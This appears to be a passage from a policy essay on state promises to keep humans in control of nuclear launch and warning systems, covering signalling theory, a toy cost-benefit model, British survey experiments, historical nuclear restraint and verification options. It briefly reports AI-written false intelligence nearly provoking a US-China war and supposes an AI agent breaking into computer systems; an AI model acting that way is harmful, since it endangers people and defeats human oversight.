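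It is more debatable whether the limits tie a state's hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has applied signalling theory to AI, counts unilateral policy statements as tying hands, along with votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test AI models. But a promise ties a state's hands only if an audience would notice it being broken and punish the state. American voters would probably punish a president who let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but they might never find out, because the government would keep such a programme among its closest secrets. Other countries have no agreed way to respond to a broken promise, and the Arms Control Association points out that the "human in the loop" principle has no accountability mechanisms. The nuclear powers also passed up the chance to tie their hands through a multilateral vote, since none of them voted for the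 2025 General Assembly resolution on human control. For now, the limits are closer to cheap talk than CSET's list suggests.

A leader who promises not to do something he never wanted to do gives up nothing and will probably keep the promise. Ford puts the Biden-Xi statement in this category. If Ford is right, a rival can believe Xi's promise but learns little from it, because the rival could have believed the same thing before Xi made it. It is more useful to ask how long Xi's reason for keeping the promise will last.

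### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon wrote about how leaders show that they will fight, whereas an official limit on AI is meant to show that a state is not dangerous. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that showing a state is not dangerous is systematically harder.

A signal can be credible without hurting an honest sender, as long as it would hurt a dishonest one. Threats often work this way. A leader who really will fight risks little by promising publicly to do so, while a bluffer might have to back down and then face the voters. Yoder finds that the most prominent signals of reassurance hurt even a sender with good intentions, because they leave it more vulnerable. A state could prove a great deal about its warning software by showing it to a rival, but the rival might then learn how to blind or deceive the software. Because honest states have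 a good reason to refuse, a dishonest state can refuse too without attracting suspicion.

Yoder identifies two further difficulties. A weak state may cooperate only because stronger states would otherwise punish it, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what it will do once it is stronger. The state receiving a friendly gesture also may not know which issue prompted it. Yoder is discussing disputes over different subjects, but a rival faces a similar problem with a promise of human control, because it cannot tell what motivated the promise.

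Some safeguards come closer to what Yoder's argument requires. A state that does not want to automate loses nothing by keeping crews and hand-operated switches in its missile silos, while one that secretly plans to automate would have to remove or bypass them. These safeguards therefore distinguish honest states from dishonest ones quite well, provided that inspections let a rival see the switches.

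### A simple model of restraint

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It treats a state's leaders as choosing whether to automate retaliation, and restraint holds while

pV + c < eL + k

The left side is what the leaders would gain from automating, and the right side is what they would lose:

- **p** is the chance that an attack would kill or cut off the leadership before it could order retaliation.
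- **V** is the value of assured retaliation.
- **c** is the coercive gain, meaning how much more a rival would concede to a state with an automated system.
- **e** is the chance that the system would launch by mistake.
- **L** is the cost of a mistaken launch.
- **k** is the value that leaders place on keeping control themselves.

| Case | Gain from automating (pV + c) | Loss from automating (eL + k) | Does restraint hold? |
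|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: pV = 4, c = 0, eL = 2, k = 3 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Leaders place no value on control (k = 0) | 4 | 2 | No |
| The risk to the leadership doubles (pV = 8) | 8 | 5 | No |
| Automation becomes useful for coercion (c = 2) | 6 | 5 | No |
| The system makes three-quarters fewer mistakes (eL = 0.5) | 4 | 3.5 | No |
| Leaders place no value on control but fear accidents more (k = 0, eL = 5) | 4 | 5 | Yes |

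At the starting point, the leaders do fear a mistaken launch and could truthfully say so. But the second row shows that this fear would not have been enough without their attachment to control, so a rival that relied on their sincere speeches about accidents would be relying on the wrong thing. The value of k can also fall. A leader who came to distrust his generals might see automation as a way to keep control, which would make k negative.

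When p doubles, the leaders still fear accidents and want control as much as before, but they are more afraid of dying before they can respond. Even a 25% rise in p would cancel the margin. The rival may have caused the rise by aiming missiles at command centres or learning to find submarines, and it could reverse the rise by pulling back some of those forces.

The coercion case calls for a different response. A state that automates because c has risen is using automation to press for a concession, not acting out of fear. A rival that pulled its forces back would be giving the state what it wanted. The rival therefore needs to know whether the state automated because of p or c, and it can't learn that from the broken promise alone.

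The fifth row describes a danger specific to promises about technology. A limit based on the shortcomings of today's AI, like the one the commander of Russia's missile forces described in 2024, weakens each time the software improves. In the first and last rows, restraint holds by the same margin, and an outsider would see no difference. But a perfectly reliable machine would remove all of the last state's reasons for restraint and less than half of the first state's. Leaders who guard their authority closely may therefore keep the narrow promise about launch decisions longer than leaders who worry only about mistakes.

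The model covers automated launch but not warning software, where leaders' attachment to control restrains automation much less. It also treats automation as the only response to a threat against the leadership. A state that would gain more than it lost by automating might still prefer to buy more submarines or give its commanders advance authority to launch, as the United States did in the Cold War. The model is mainly useful for showing what a rival should look at. Governments can estimate p from each other's submarines, mobile missiles and command posts, whereas e and k depend on secret tests and private opinions.

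### Does automation make threats more effective?

Researchers can study whether c is really above zero. Nuclear threats over anything short of national survival are hard to believe, since carrying one out against another nuclear power would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation could solve this problem for the state making the threat. They compare automating launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A computer does not hold back for fear of retaliation unless it is programmed to. Automated launch is thus an extreme way for a state to tie its own hands, in support of a threat rather than a promise of restraint.

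They tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025 and Vladimir Putin was still president. He threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed in both versions that he had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

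Participants in the first survey read a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped it from the other two surveys because a real system might include an override. Each member of the public saw either the automated threat or the threat under Putin's control. The Members of Parliament (MPs) saw both, in random order, because there were too few to split into groups. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from those to the threat under Putin's control.

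| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for intervening anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

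In the first survey, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 percent when it was not, but between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these views, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already changed opinion about as much as it could. Adding automation to a threat would therefore do an aggressor less harm than the researchers had predicted.

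The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without it, yet they were less willing to intervene when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The result could also be due to chance, since only one of the three outcomes measured among the MPs differed significantly, with a p-value of about 0.02 in a sample of 117 people.

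An earlier version of the study also compared both nuclear threats with a vaguer warning from Putin, which all respondents read first and which did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found that MPs' opposition to intervening was 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale after the automated threat than after the vague warning. It was 0.39 points higher after an explicit nuclear threat that left Putin in control. An aggressor could thus have obtained about 70 percent of the effect on MPs by making an explicit nuclear threat without automation.

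A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), calls the changes in opinion "meaningful but modest". That seems right, and the experiment probably overstates the effect a real aggressor could expect. Respondents knew from the scenario that the system was running, but no real government would be certain of that. They also answered a questionnaire without consulting advisers or allies, or talking to Moscow again. The evidence supports a value of c a little above zero, at least in a crisis over someone else's territory. That could persuade a government already close to automating, but it would probably not persuade a secure one.

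The scenario also predates Russia's 2026 statement on human judgement, so the experiments can't show whether British MPs would take an automated threat more seriously, or dismiss it as a bluff, if it contradicted what the government making it had said before.

### The incentive to bluff

If an automated threat works better, a leader may be tempted to announce an automated system that doesn't exist, to gain the coercive advantage without the risk of a mistaken launch. Schwartz and Horowitz think such claims would be very hard to check, because no state would let an enemy search its source code for weaknesses. Rivals would have to rely on spies and intercepted communications, and judge whether the leader seemed desperate enough to take the risk of automating. The claim would be more believable from a state losing a war, or from a regime known to distrust its own officers, than from a state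 with little at stake.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, whichever kind of signal they use. He admitted that this was puzzling, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real crisis. Nuclear automation looks like a case where it might not apply. Leaders who falsely claim to have switched on an automated system damage their reputation only if somebody discovers the lie. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a reasonable chance that the claim is true might be enough to make an opponent consider backing down more seriously.

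A government with an official limit might instead hide a system that it has built. Which lie to expect depends on why the state wants automation. A state that breaks its limit to coerce rivals has to reveal the system, or at least hint at it, because rivals won't fear a system they don't know about. A state that fears an attack will kill its leaders can break its limit secretly. Publicity would help it deter the attack, but Soviet leaders still kept Perimeter secret. The absence of automated threats is therefore reasonable evidence that no state is using automation to coerce others, but poor evidence that none has built a system to retaliate after its leaders are dead.

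### China's no-first-use pledge

States have set themselves nuclear limits before. In 1964, China pledged not to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. It has kept that pledge for over sixty years, including during its 1969 border fighting with the Soviet Union, a far stronger nuclear power.

For most of that time China would have gained nothing by breaking its pledge. As late as the early 2000s it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, which had thousands of warheads to reply with. Most analysts also think China stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so a surprise attack would have required preparations an enemy might notice. China's force was badly suited to striking first, and outsiders could see a good part of it, which supported the pledge much better than repeating it did.

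Yoder's point about rising powers applies to China. Schwartz and Horowitz put its arsenal at roughly 600 warheads now and expect around 1,500 by 2035. Satellite photographs published in 2021 showed China building hundreds of new missile silos. China may only want more of its weapons to survive an attack, which is consistent with its pledge. But the old evidence for the pledge is becoming weaker, because it came from a period when China had no realistic alternative. Foreign analysts have therefore become sensitive to small changes in wording. When a Chinese defence white paper left out the pledge in 2013, they debated whether the policy had changed until Chinese officials said it had not.

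The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, as China had in 1964. Its force was very different from China's, and its own officials later disagreed about whether it had planned to strike first. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces had become much weaker and it had more use for a nuclear threat, while China has not withdrawn its own. The two pledges were worded almost identically, so the wording was a poor guide to which would last.

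It is harder to tell whether a state has broken a promise about AI than a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If China broke its no-first-use pledge, the whole world would know, though only after the attack. But a state could replace the crew in a bunker with software without anyone outside noticing. Even after a nuclear exchange, there might be no way to establish whether a person or a program had ordered the launches.

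### The presidential initiatives of 1991

The end of the Cold War offers a better model of effective unilateral restraint. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took the country's strategic bombers and 450 older land-based missiles off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar cuts and took 503 Soviet intercontinental missiles off alert. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended Gorbachev's promises on behalf of Russia.

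The American share included about 2,150 warheads for ground forces. Some 1,300 of these were artillery shells and 850 were for short-range Lance missiles. The United States also removed about 500 warheads from ships, submarines and naval aircraft. It finished dismantling its nuclear artillery shells in 2003.

The Soviet share was larger and far less certain. Estimates of how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, so nobody outside Russia could calculate what proportion it destroyed. Russia later said it had cut the stockpile by three-quarters, but the initiatives included no inspections and required no exchange of data, and no outsider has confirmed that figure. American officials have complained since the 2000s that Russia did not keep all its promises, particularly the one to eliminate warheads for its ground forces. Recent American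 estimates are that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical weapons, so even if it broke some promises, it almost certainly got rid of many thousands of warheads without a treaty.

Both kinds of motive contributed to this success. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and Washington feared that nuclear weapons scattered across a collapsing country might fall into the wrong hands. But the weapons Bush asked his armed forces to give up had also lost much of their value to them. The Lance missiles in West Germany could hardly reach beyond countries that were no longer enemies, and many naval officers regarded nuclear weapons at sea as a burden that took up space and complicated port visits. The cuts were still real, because a destroyed warhead is a sunk cost and would take years to replace.

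Leaders announced the limits on AI unilaterally and hoped that rivals would copy them, as with the 1991 initiatives. Unlike those initiatives, the limits did not involve destroying anything, so a state could abandon its limit as fast as it could write and install the software. The closest equivalent to scrapping artillery shells would be to remove equipment that an automated system would need, such as a link that can pass launch codes to missiles without a crew.

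Bush's promises were not permanent either. He said the weapons would stay off ships and submarines under normal circumstances, which left room to put them back. Congress later funded, over the Biden administration's objections, a nuclear cruise missile that would return such weapons to attack submarines after more than 30 years. To the extent that the United States kept the old weapons out of use because they were inconvenient, its restraint lasted only until enough people wanted a new one.

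### Can a law tie a state's hands?

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend an international agreement against automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law. They accept that checking compliance might be impossible, but think a formal commitment would increase the penalty for cheating. In the model, a penalty for breaking the promise is an extra term on the right-hand side. To preserve restraint when the risk to the leadership doubles, the penalty would have to be greater than 3, which is more than the total value the leaders place on keeping control, so a week of bad press would not be enough.

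The United States has the only such law so far. That law, section 1638, merely declares a policy, although AI Frontiers lists it among laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions". A president who ignored it could expect angry hearings, but officials who carried out the president's wishes probably would not be prosecuted.

A ban on spending would be more of an obstacle, since American officials who knowingly spend money against the orders of Congress can in principle go to prison, although prosecutors have apparently never brought such a case. The 2023 bill covered only the use of an autonomous launch system, so a violation would occur only when the missiles were launched. A ban on designing, buying or testing such a system would apply years earlier, when engineers, contractors, auditors and congressional staff could still notice a violation and object to it or leak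 it. The fear of a leak is one reason audience costs could work even in a secret programme.

Congress used this method before in its defence act for fiscal 1994, which banned research and development that could lead to production of new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons. The ban lasted about ten years, until Congress repealed it at the request of the George W. Bush administration. The law did not bind the country permanently, but the government had to argue for the change in public, where other countries could follow the argument and draw their own conclusions. That warning may be the most valuable thing an American law can offer a rival worried about automation.

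Lawyers would still have room to interpret such a law. A president might claim that Congress cannot limit how a commander in chief responds to an attack, or that a person made the decision to launch when he switched the system on. Congress could address the second claim by requiring a separate human act for each launch after the attack has begun. The first claim would probably not reach a court in time.

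In China, Russia and North Korea, the leader effectively controls the legislature, so a law would show what he wanted others to believe but do little to restrain him. Outsiders take North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation seriously because Kim Jong Un wants to survive, not because they expect his parliament to punish him for breaking it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research finding that autocrats do face some audience costs, perhaps with other powerful figures in the regime, but these would be hard for a foreigner to measure. An American senator could fairly object that identical laws in the United States and China would restrain only the United States. That objection is weaker if the United States doesn't want to automate its launches anyway, because the law would then prohibit nothing it wants to do.

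All these penalties come later, after an election, a trial or a loss of reputation. They can influence a government deciding in peacetime whether to build a system, or a leader who wants to threaten a neighbour and expects to stay in office. They matter much less once nuclear war has begun. Ford doubts that leaders would give high priority to keeping the Biden-Xi promise "if the world were already burning". A limit can still restrain them then if the state never built the software or links that automated launch requires.

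## What can be verified, and what each motive requires

A rival would like to know whether a state has built the software and links that automated launch requires, and it can't find out from speeches. It needs verification, which means gathering evidence that lets one state judge whether another keeps a commitment. "Human control" is too broad to check all at once, but it contains three narrower claims:

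- **No automatic path:** nothing in the system can launch a weapon without a human act.
- **Human authorisation:** a person with the proper authority has to approve the launch.
- **A real chance to refuse:** that person has enough time and independent information to say no.

One of these claims can be true of a state while another is false. A state could require the president's approval for every launch in peacetime but keep an automatic launch system that it could switch on in a war. It could also have no automatic system but let a junior officer launch without anyone else's approval. If Perimeter had a crew, the crew could refuse to launch but had little information to base that decision on.

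### Why missiles are easier to count

Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines, which are large and slow to build. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how states have verified agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. To check the arsenal limits, each side relied on satellites and presumably spies, and under some agreements the two sides also told each other the number, type and location of their weapons and inspected each other's. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest verification system in each of the three groups. But those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record.

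Inspectors could also rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check such a reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent, because methods for working out what goes on inside a neural network are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

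To prove that no automatic path exists, a state would have to account for every route by which an order can reach a weapon. In the American case, those routes run through some 250 component systems. An automatic path might not even involve AI, since a few lines of ordinary code could connect a sensor to a transmitter, and a technician could install that code after an inspection.

Human authorisation is easier to show, because a crew can demonstrate its procedure. The demonstration proves that a person can launch the missile, but it doesn't rule out that something else could launch it too.

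A real chance to refuse is the hardest of the three to check. It depends on how long officers have, what they have learned to expect from the software and whether they have another source of information. It also depends partly on the rival, whose missiles may take 30 minutes to arrive or only six. Some of the software that matters isn't part of NC3. War on the Rocks (2026) describes an episode in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran, in which false intelligence written by AI almost brought Washington and Beijing to war. Even if war was less close than described, inspectors who examined only nuclear systems would have missed the cause.

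### What reassures a rival can also help it attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when they could all save money by doing so. They argue that a state has to let others monitor its compliance, and that this monitoring can threaten its security. Inspections thorough enough to convince a rival that the state is complying may also show the rival how to defeat it in a war. Coe and Vaynman apply this argument to Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, to the great powers between the world wars and to the superpowers in the Cold War.

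In simplified form, a deal is possible only if

what the rival needs to see ≤ what the inspected state can safely show.

Counting missiles often meets this condition. The rival needs numbers and locations, and a state with submarines at sea can reveal where its silos are without losing its ability to retaliate. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

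The condition is much harder to meet for NC3. A complete list of the ways an order can reach a missile would help a rival confirm that none of them is automatic. The rival could also use the list to work out which bunkers, antennas and relay aircraft to destroy in order to prevent retaliation. States with fragile command systems have the most to lose from such a list, so they are the least likely to allow inspection. Rivals most need to inspect these states because they are also the most likely to want automated retaliation.

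A state can reduce the risk of being inspected in two ways. It can look for methods that prove compliance and reveal little else, as the neutron detector's method presumably did. It can also make its command system harder to destroy, so that it has less to fear from what inspectors learn. Mobile command posts would do this, and they would also weaken the case for automation.

States also resist inspection for reasons other than secrecy. Baker lists cost, disruption, commercial secrets, sovereignty and the trouble of passing new laws among the pressures on past negotiations. A government that cites national security may therefore have a more ordinary objection, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does.

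### Declarations and demonstrations

The least demanding measure is a declaration more detailed than the existing limits. A state could list the steps at which a person must act, identify which of those steps use AI, and define its terms. This would show what the state would let others hold it to. A general declaration would reveal little, and a state could make even a detailed one misleading by lying or leaving something out.

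Shared definitions would leave governments fewer excuses, though they can't prove compliance by themselves. If governments agreed that sorting radar tracks is a "critical" action, a government that left it to unsupervised software would have to stop, admit it or lie. If it lied, a rival's spies would have a specific claim to disprove.

International nuclear inspectors at first concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. According to Baker, Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Inspectors now also receive tips from national intelligence agencies and investigate suspicious sites. A list of human-controlled steps would have the same weakness as the early declarations if nobody could ask about a bunker it left out.

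Demonstrations of procedure would provide a little more evidence. Foreign officers could watch a crew in a training simulator receive an order, check it and turn their keys. This would be more convincing if the visitors secretly told one crew member to refuse and then saw the simulated launch stop. They would learn how human authorisation works at that post, but also how long each step takes, which would be useful to an attacker. The host could also stage the demonstration using a procedure its real crews don't follow.

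A host might also run a drill with a false alarm to show that its officers have a real chance to refuse. But it would choose good officers and an alarm they could recognise as false, so observers would learn little about how officers would behave in a real crisis.

### Physical separation and hardware interlocks

Physical separation means that no cable or radio link connects the computers running analysis software to the equipment that releases weapons. A hardware interlock is a device that keeps a circuit open until a person does something, such as turning a key, whatever the software commands. Both can provide evidence that no automatic path exists at a particular site, and an interlock also supports the claim of human authorisation. Inspectors can look at a switch, trace its wires and test it, but neither measure shows whether the person at the switch has a real chance to refuse.

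The inspectors would also learn where a saboteur could stop a launch. If a missile can't fire until a certain circuit closes, an enemy who knows about the circuit may try to keep it open. The host could reduce this danger by showing the inspectors a standard component away from the sites where it is used, but they would then have to trust that those sites use the same one.

A state could defeat these measures by adding a second link, fitting a motor that turns the key, or rewiring the circuit after the visit. Seals and cameras would make this harder, and inspectors already use surveillance equipment at civilian nuclear plants. But a state would be much less willing to leave a foreign camera inside a missile silo.

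The chance of detection also depends on how many sites a state has altered. Suppose a country with 300 silos has secretly bypassed the crew's switches at 30 of them. Inspectors who visit 10 silos at random, and recognise every bypass they see, have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one. If the country altered only three silos, their chance is about 10 percent. If it put the automatic path in a bunker it never declared, inspectors could visit all 300 silos and find nothing. Perimeter would have been such a case, since it relied on a few command rockets to launch the rest.

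Separation may also conflict with what armed forces want from their networks. The Pentagon is trying to connect sensors and commanders across all its services through a programme called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Fujimoto and Benz point out that integrating NC3 is one of the programme's five lines of effort. Such links could help the president's orders get through after an attack, and they don't imply automated launch. But the United States would have to explain each new connection if it wanted to show a rival that its analysis software could not reach its weapons.

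### Inspecting the software

Inspectors with access to the source code could look for a function that sends a launch order without human input. They could also record a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the code that changes whenever the code does. On a later visit, they could compare hashes instead of rereading the code.

Such an inspection would show only what one program did on one day. Software needs frequent updates, if only to fix security flaws, so a changed hash would usually have an innocent explanation. The state could show inspectors one version and run another, or tamper with the computer that calculates the hash. If the program contained a neural network, inspectors with full access to the real program still might not be able to predict how it would respond to an attack unlike anything in its training.

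Software inspection also reveals more than any other measure, since inspectors who learn enough about a warning program to trust it may also learn how to fool it. Schwartz and Horowitz judge that no state would let an enemy search its source code, which seems right for any system in service.

Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), published by CSET, proposes ways to support both arms inspections and continuous verification. Continuous verification answers the objection that software can change overnight, between inspections. In NC3, however, it would probably require keeping a device that the rival trusts attached to the host's nuclear command network. The host would suspect that the device was spying or could disable the network in a crisis. If the host built the device, the rival would suspect that it was sending false reports.

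Baker is more hopeful about verifying AI agreements, but he considers rules on training large models, not on nuclear command. Such training requires thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and he suggests building checks into the chips. With the right preparations, he thinks the difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. An automatic launch path needs no such chips, and Perimeter's designers used 1980s electronics. A model that drafts strike options might need a data centre for its training, but chip inspectors could not distinguish it from a civilian model that somebody later installed in a command post.

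His account of how inspection systems grow is more useful for NC3. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Two governments could likewise start with equipment that matters little, such as a launch control centre that one of them is about to scrap. They would learn how to inspect an interlock without exposing a system in use.

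### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that error, accident or intrusion could lead to their use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and the Pentagon began another in 2022. Because the review involves no foreign inspectors, it can examine secrets that no treaty would open to inspection.

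The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent reviews that cover AI. The organisation campaigns for such reviews, but its reasons are sound. It argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that people remained central to decisions and that engineers could test the technology adequately, but that AI may undermine all three assumptions. The organisation also doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has left them so little time to decide that they need AI to keep up.

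A review is the best available way to find out whether people have a real chance to refuse. Reviewers with security clearances could run surprise drills, measure how often officers overrule the software, and find out what the officers would do if it stopped working. They could also trace how far a false report from an ordinary intelligence system got.

A rival would see only the published findings, which might include how many serious faults the reviewers found, how many the armed forces had corrected and the minimum time officers must have to check an alarm. A report that disclosed embarrassing faults would be more believable than one that listed none, but it would also give the rival clues about weaknesses. A government could defeat the measure by choosing friendly reviewers, narrowing their instructions or classifying damaging findings.

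The US Senate committee that wanted to extend the Pentagon's review in 2024 asked where AI could help. That is a reasonable question, but reviewers asked to find uses for a technology may be less inclined to look for reasons not to use it.

Unlike the other measures, reviews reduce the risk of an accident even if the rival believes none of the report. A state can therefore begin reviews without waiting for an agreement.

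### Incident channels and the US-China dialogue

Confidence-building measures are voluntary exchanges, notices or communication channels that lower the risk of states misreading each other but don't prove compliance. War on the Rocks traces them to the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They agreed on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972 and created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. The centers' work expanded in 2013 to include cyber incidents. In October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

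The United States and China took a step in this direction in September 2026. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the same two arrangements without that term.

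When it announced the channel, the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country.

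That is quite different from a missile-warning program reporting a false attack. The two subjects could still overlap, for example if an AI agent broke into a nuclear network. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command and control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before their release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said their understanding was that "no major military operation should be launched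 without a human being involved".

This covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, so it is broader than the sentence agreed in Lima, but it is also looser. A person can be "involved" in an operation without having the power to stop it, and each government can decide which operations count as "major". The public account comes from a treasury secretary's television interview. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", a statement that does not mention military operations.

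Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when the countries would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how their understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue, again within the trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who chaired the September round, are senior enough to reach an agreement, but neither runs a nuclear command system. Military officers from the two countries meet separately. They discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times'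 *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If the AI dialogue is to cover warning software, some of these officers will probably have to join it.

An incident channel can't establish any of the three claims about human control. It could give an officer or leader another source of information during an alarm, and so a slightly better chance to refuse. A state that used the channel would reveal that something had gone wrong. A state could also defeat the channel by saying nothing or, in the worst case, by sending a reassuring message to cover a real attack. Leaders would therefore be unwise to ignore good sensor data because of a phone call, but a call could persuade them to wait when the data were doubtful.

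A record of honest reports would make such a call more believable. The best test would be whether a state reports an embarrassing incident that the other side could not have discovered. War on the Rocks adds that departures from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning, but warns that talks can become an end in themselves and that states can easily leave such arrangements. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

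The following table gives a rough judgement of how much evidence each measure could provide if a state cooperated in good faith.

| Measure | No automatic path | Human authorisation | A real chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and shared definitions | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Demonstrations of procedure | None | Some, at the post shown | Little |
| Separation and interlocks | Some, at the sites inspected | Strong, at the sites inspected | None |
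| Software inspection | Some, until the next update | Some, until the next update | Little |
| Fail-safe review with published findings | Some, if the rival trusts the reviewers | Some, if the rival trusts the reviewers | Some, and more than the other measures |
| Incident channel | None | None | None, though it may improve that chance |

### Which checks suit which motive

Rivals can't insist on every check, so they should choose those aimed at the promise a state is most likely to break. Which promise that is depends on why the state agreed to restrict AI.

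**Leaders who guard their own authority** will normally keep machines away from the launch order without outside pressure. A rival that spent years negotiating access to their launch switches would mostly confirm what it could already assume. These leaders have much less reason to limit AI in warning or planning, so these decision-support systems need the most checking. The rival should press for definitions that cover warning software, a minimum time to check an alarm, and a fail-safe review of both the software and the time allowed.

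The exception is leaders who fear both an attack and their own officers. They may want automated retaliation, so launch authority does need checking in their case. The first signs of this motive would appear outside the software, for instance in a purge of senior commanders or new threats to the leadership's bunkers.

**Leaders who fear an accident in their own forces** have reason to look for faults even if no one is monitoring them. A rival can help them by exchanging general lessons about false alarms and testing, which is roughly what Bessent proposed for civilian models. The rival should still ask how they measure success, because a government that sincerely believes its software prevents accidents may be slow to notice that officers have stopped questioning it.

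**When restraint depends on the rival**, both sides need evidence that the other is keeping its limit, because each will loosen its own if it thinks the other has done so. Neither will want to open its systems first, so they would have to exchange visits or findings of similar value at the same time. Much of the evidence would have nothing to do with AI. If China's restraint depends on its leaders' confidence that they would survive a first strike, the position of American missiles and submarines may affect it more than American software. Satellites can observe some of those forces without anyone's permission, but not submarines at sea.

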